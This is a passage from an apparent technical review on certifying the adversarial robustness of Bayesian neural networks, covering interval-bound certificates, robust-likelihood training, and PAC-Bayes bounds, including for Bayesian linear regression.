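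The number of weights is the main obstacle. A box that extends three standard deviations either way covers 99.7% of the distribution of one weight, but only about 7% of the joint distribution of 1,000 independent weights. The smallest one-layer network in the table has about 100,000 weights, and a single box must extend 4.5 standard deviations in every direction to cover half of the posterior. A box that wide was feasible only because the posterior was very narrow. In the networks taken from the 2020 paper, the standard deviations were around 0.00001, so the draws were nearly identical and the BNNs were almost standard networks. Batten and colleagues trained the 2 × 50 network themselves, with standard deviations about a hundred times larger.

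*Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) adds upper bounds on P_safe. With both upper and lower bounds, a user can tell whether a low lower bound comes from an unsafe network or a loose calculation.

### A share of safe networks is not a safe average

A BNN's label comes from the averaged prediction, and P_safe is about the separate networks. The two can come apart in either direction.

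Suppose that 60% of the networks are safe, meaning that they always give the true class the highest probability. If they give it 40% and a rival class 35%, while an attack can make the remaining networks give the rival 100%, the average may be 24% for the true class and 61% for the rival. The average prediction can therefore be wrong even though P_safe is 60%. Conversely, if three networks each fail under a different change, P_safe is zero because none of them is safe, but the other two can outvote whichever one fails. People hope to get this benefit from averaging, but P_safe does not measure it.

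Under a stricter definition, a network is "safe" if it gives the true class a probability above a for every permitted input. If a share P of the networks is safe, the average probability of the true class across all the networks is at least a·P. With a at 60% and P at 90%, that average is at least 54%, so the label cannot change.

### Building the bound into the likelihood

Wicker, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness*, certified the averaged prediction directly, and trained BNNs to make this easier. They replaced the usual likelihood of a label with a robust one:

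p(y|x, θ) = λ · p_θ(y|x) + (1 − λ) · min over permitted x′ of p_θ(y|x′)

With λ at 0.25, the worst case gets three-quarters of the weight. Interval bounds give a lower limit on the minimum. Because the formula applies to one setting of the network's weights at a time, the ordinary intervals for a standard network are enough. Any method of approximating the posterior, including HMC, can then use the new likelihood.

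To certify an image, they calculate bounds for each stored network. They average the lower bounds for the true class and the upper bounds for each other class, and the label is safe if the first average is higher. The best results were:

| Dataset | Network | L-infinity limit | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | One hidden layer, 512 units | 0.1 | about 75% |
| Fashion-MNIST | One hidden layer, 512 units | 0.1 | about 73% |
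| CIFAR-10 | Two convolutional and two fully connected layers | 1/255 | about 50% |

On MNIST, BNNs trained normally had a certified accuracy of zero. So did BNNs trained on PGD attacks, although about 80% of their predictions survived PGD. Training with the interval bounds also made the networks less confident about images from other datasets.

The main experiments do not compare these BNNs with a standard network trained on the same bounds. Wicker and colleagues describe the CIFAR-10 result as comparable to the best for standard networks, but comparison with other published figures is less favourable. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues tested a certified network that scored 87% on MNIST at a limit of 0.4, and Tramèr cited one that scored 39% on CIFAR-10 at 4/255. Both limits are four times those used for the BNNs. The networks had different designs, so this shows only that certified BNNs were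 not ahead.

Averaging is also unlikely to help much here, because the certificate assumes a separate worst-case change for each stored network, whereas a real attacker has to choose one change for all of them. The certificate therefore ignores any benefit from networks failing in different places, and any certified accuracy has to come from networks that are robust individually. The calculation uses nothing specific to a posterior and would work just as well for an ordinary ensemble of the same size. The guarantee holds exactly only if the BNN reuses the same stored weights. If it draws new weights for each image, the guarantee becomes statistical.

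### Bounds on the average loss under attack

PAC-Bayes theory gives a different kind of guarantee. Instead of certifying one image, it limits the average loss on new data of models drawn from a distribution over weights. In a simple form, with probability at least 1 − β over the choice of n training examples,

loss on new data ≤ training loss + [ KL( posterior ‖ prior ) + log(1/β) ] / n + slack

where the slack depends on how variable the loss is. Here a distribution over weights is essential, since the bound is a statement about that distribution.

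*A PAC-Bayes Analysis of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) applied PAC-Bayesian analysis to majority-vote classifiers under attack. Its bounds limit the error averaged over a set of perturbations, which is easier to bound than the worst-case error. In the paper's experiments, however, the bounds were also above the error under the usual worst-case definition. *Improving Robust Generalization by Direct PAC-Bayesian Bound Minimization* (2023) uses a PAC-Bayesian bound as a training objective, to narrow the gap between robust accuracy on training images and on new ones.

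Sabanayagam, Tsuchida and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression*, treated the worst case exactly, but for a much simpler model. A linear model predicts θ·x, and an attacker who moves x by an L2 distance δ can shift this prediction by at most δ‖θ‖. The worst-case loss therefore has a closed form:

( |y − θ·x| + δ‖θ‖ )² / 2σ² + constant

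Replacing the ordinary loss with this one gives a "robust posterior", which favours small weights that fit the data. With δ at 0.1, its average loss under attack was lower than the ordinary posterior's on all seven standard regression datasets tested. The differences were small. The loss fell from 1.254 to 1.218 on one dataset and from 1.219 to 1.218 on another, and the loss on unaltered data was slightly higher on five of the seven.

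Sabanayagam and colleagues call their bounds the first rigorous PAC-Bayes bounds for adversarial robustness. This overlooks the 2021 analysis, though theirs do seem to be the first for this kind of posterior. The bounds are loose by an amount that does not shrink as the training set grows and that depends on the length of the true parameter vector, which a user would not normally know. They also require a narrow prior. The formula for the worst-case loss extends to other linear models, such as logistic regression, but it requires the attack to have a simple best direction, which does not exist for a neural network.
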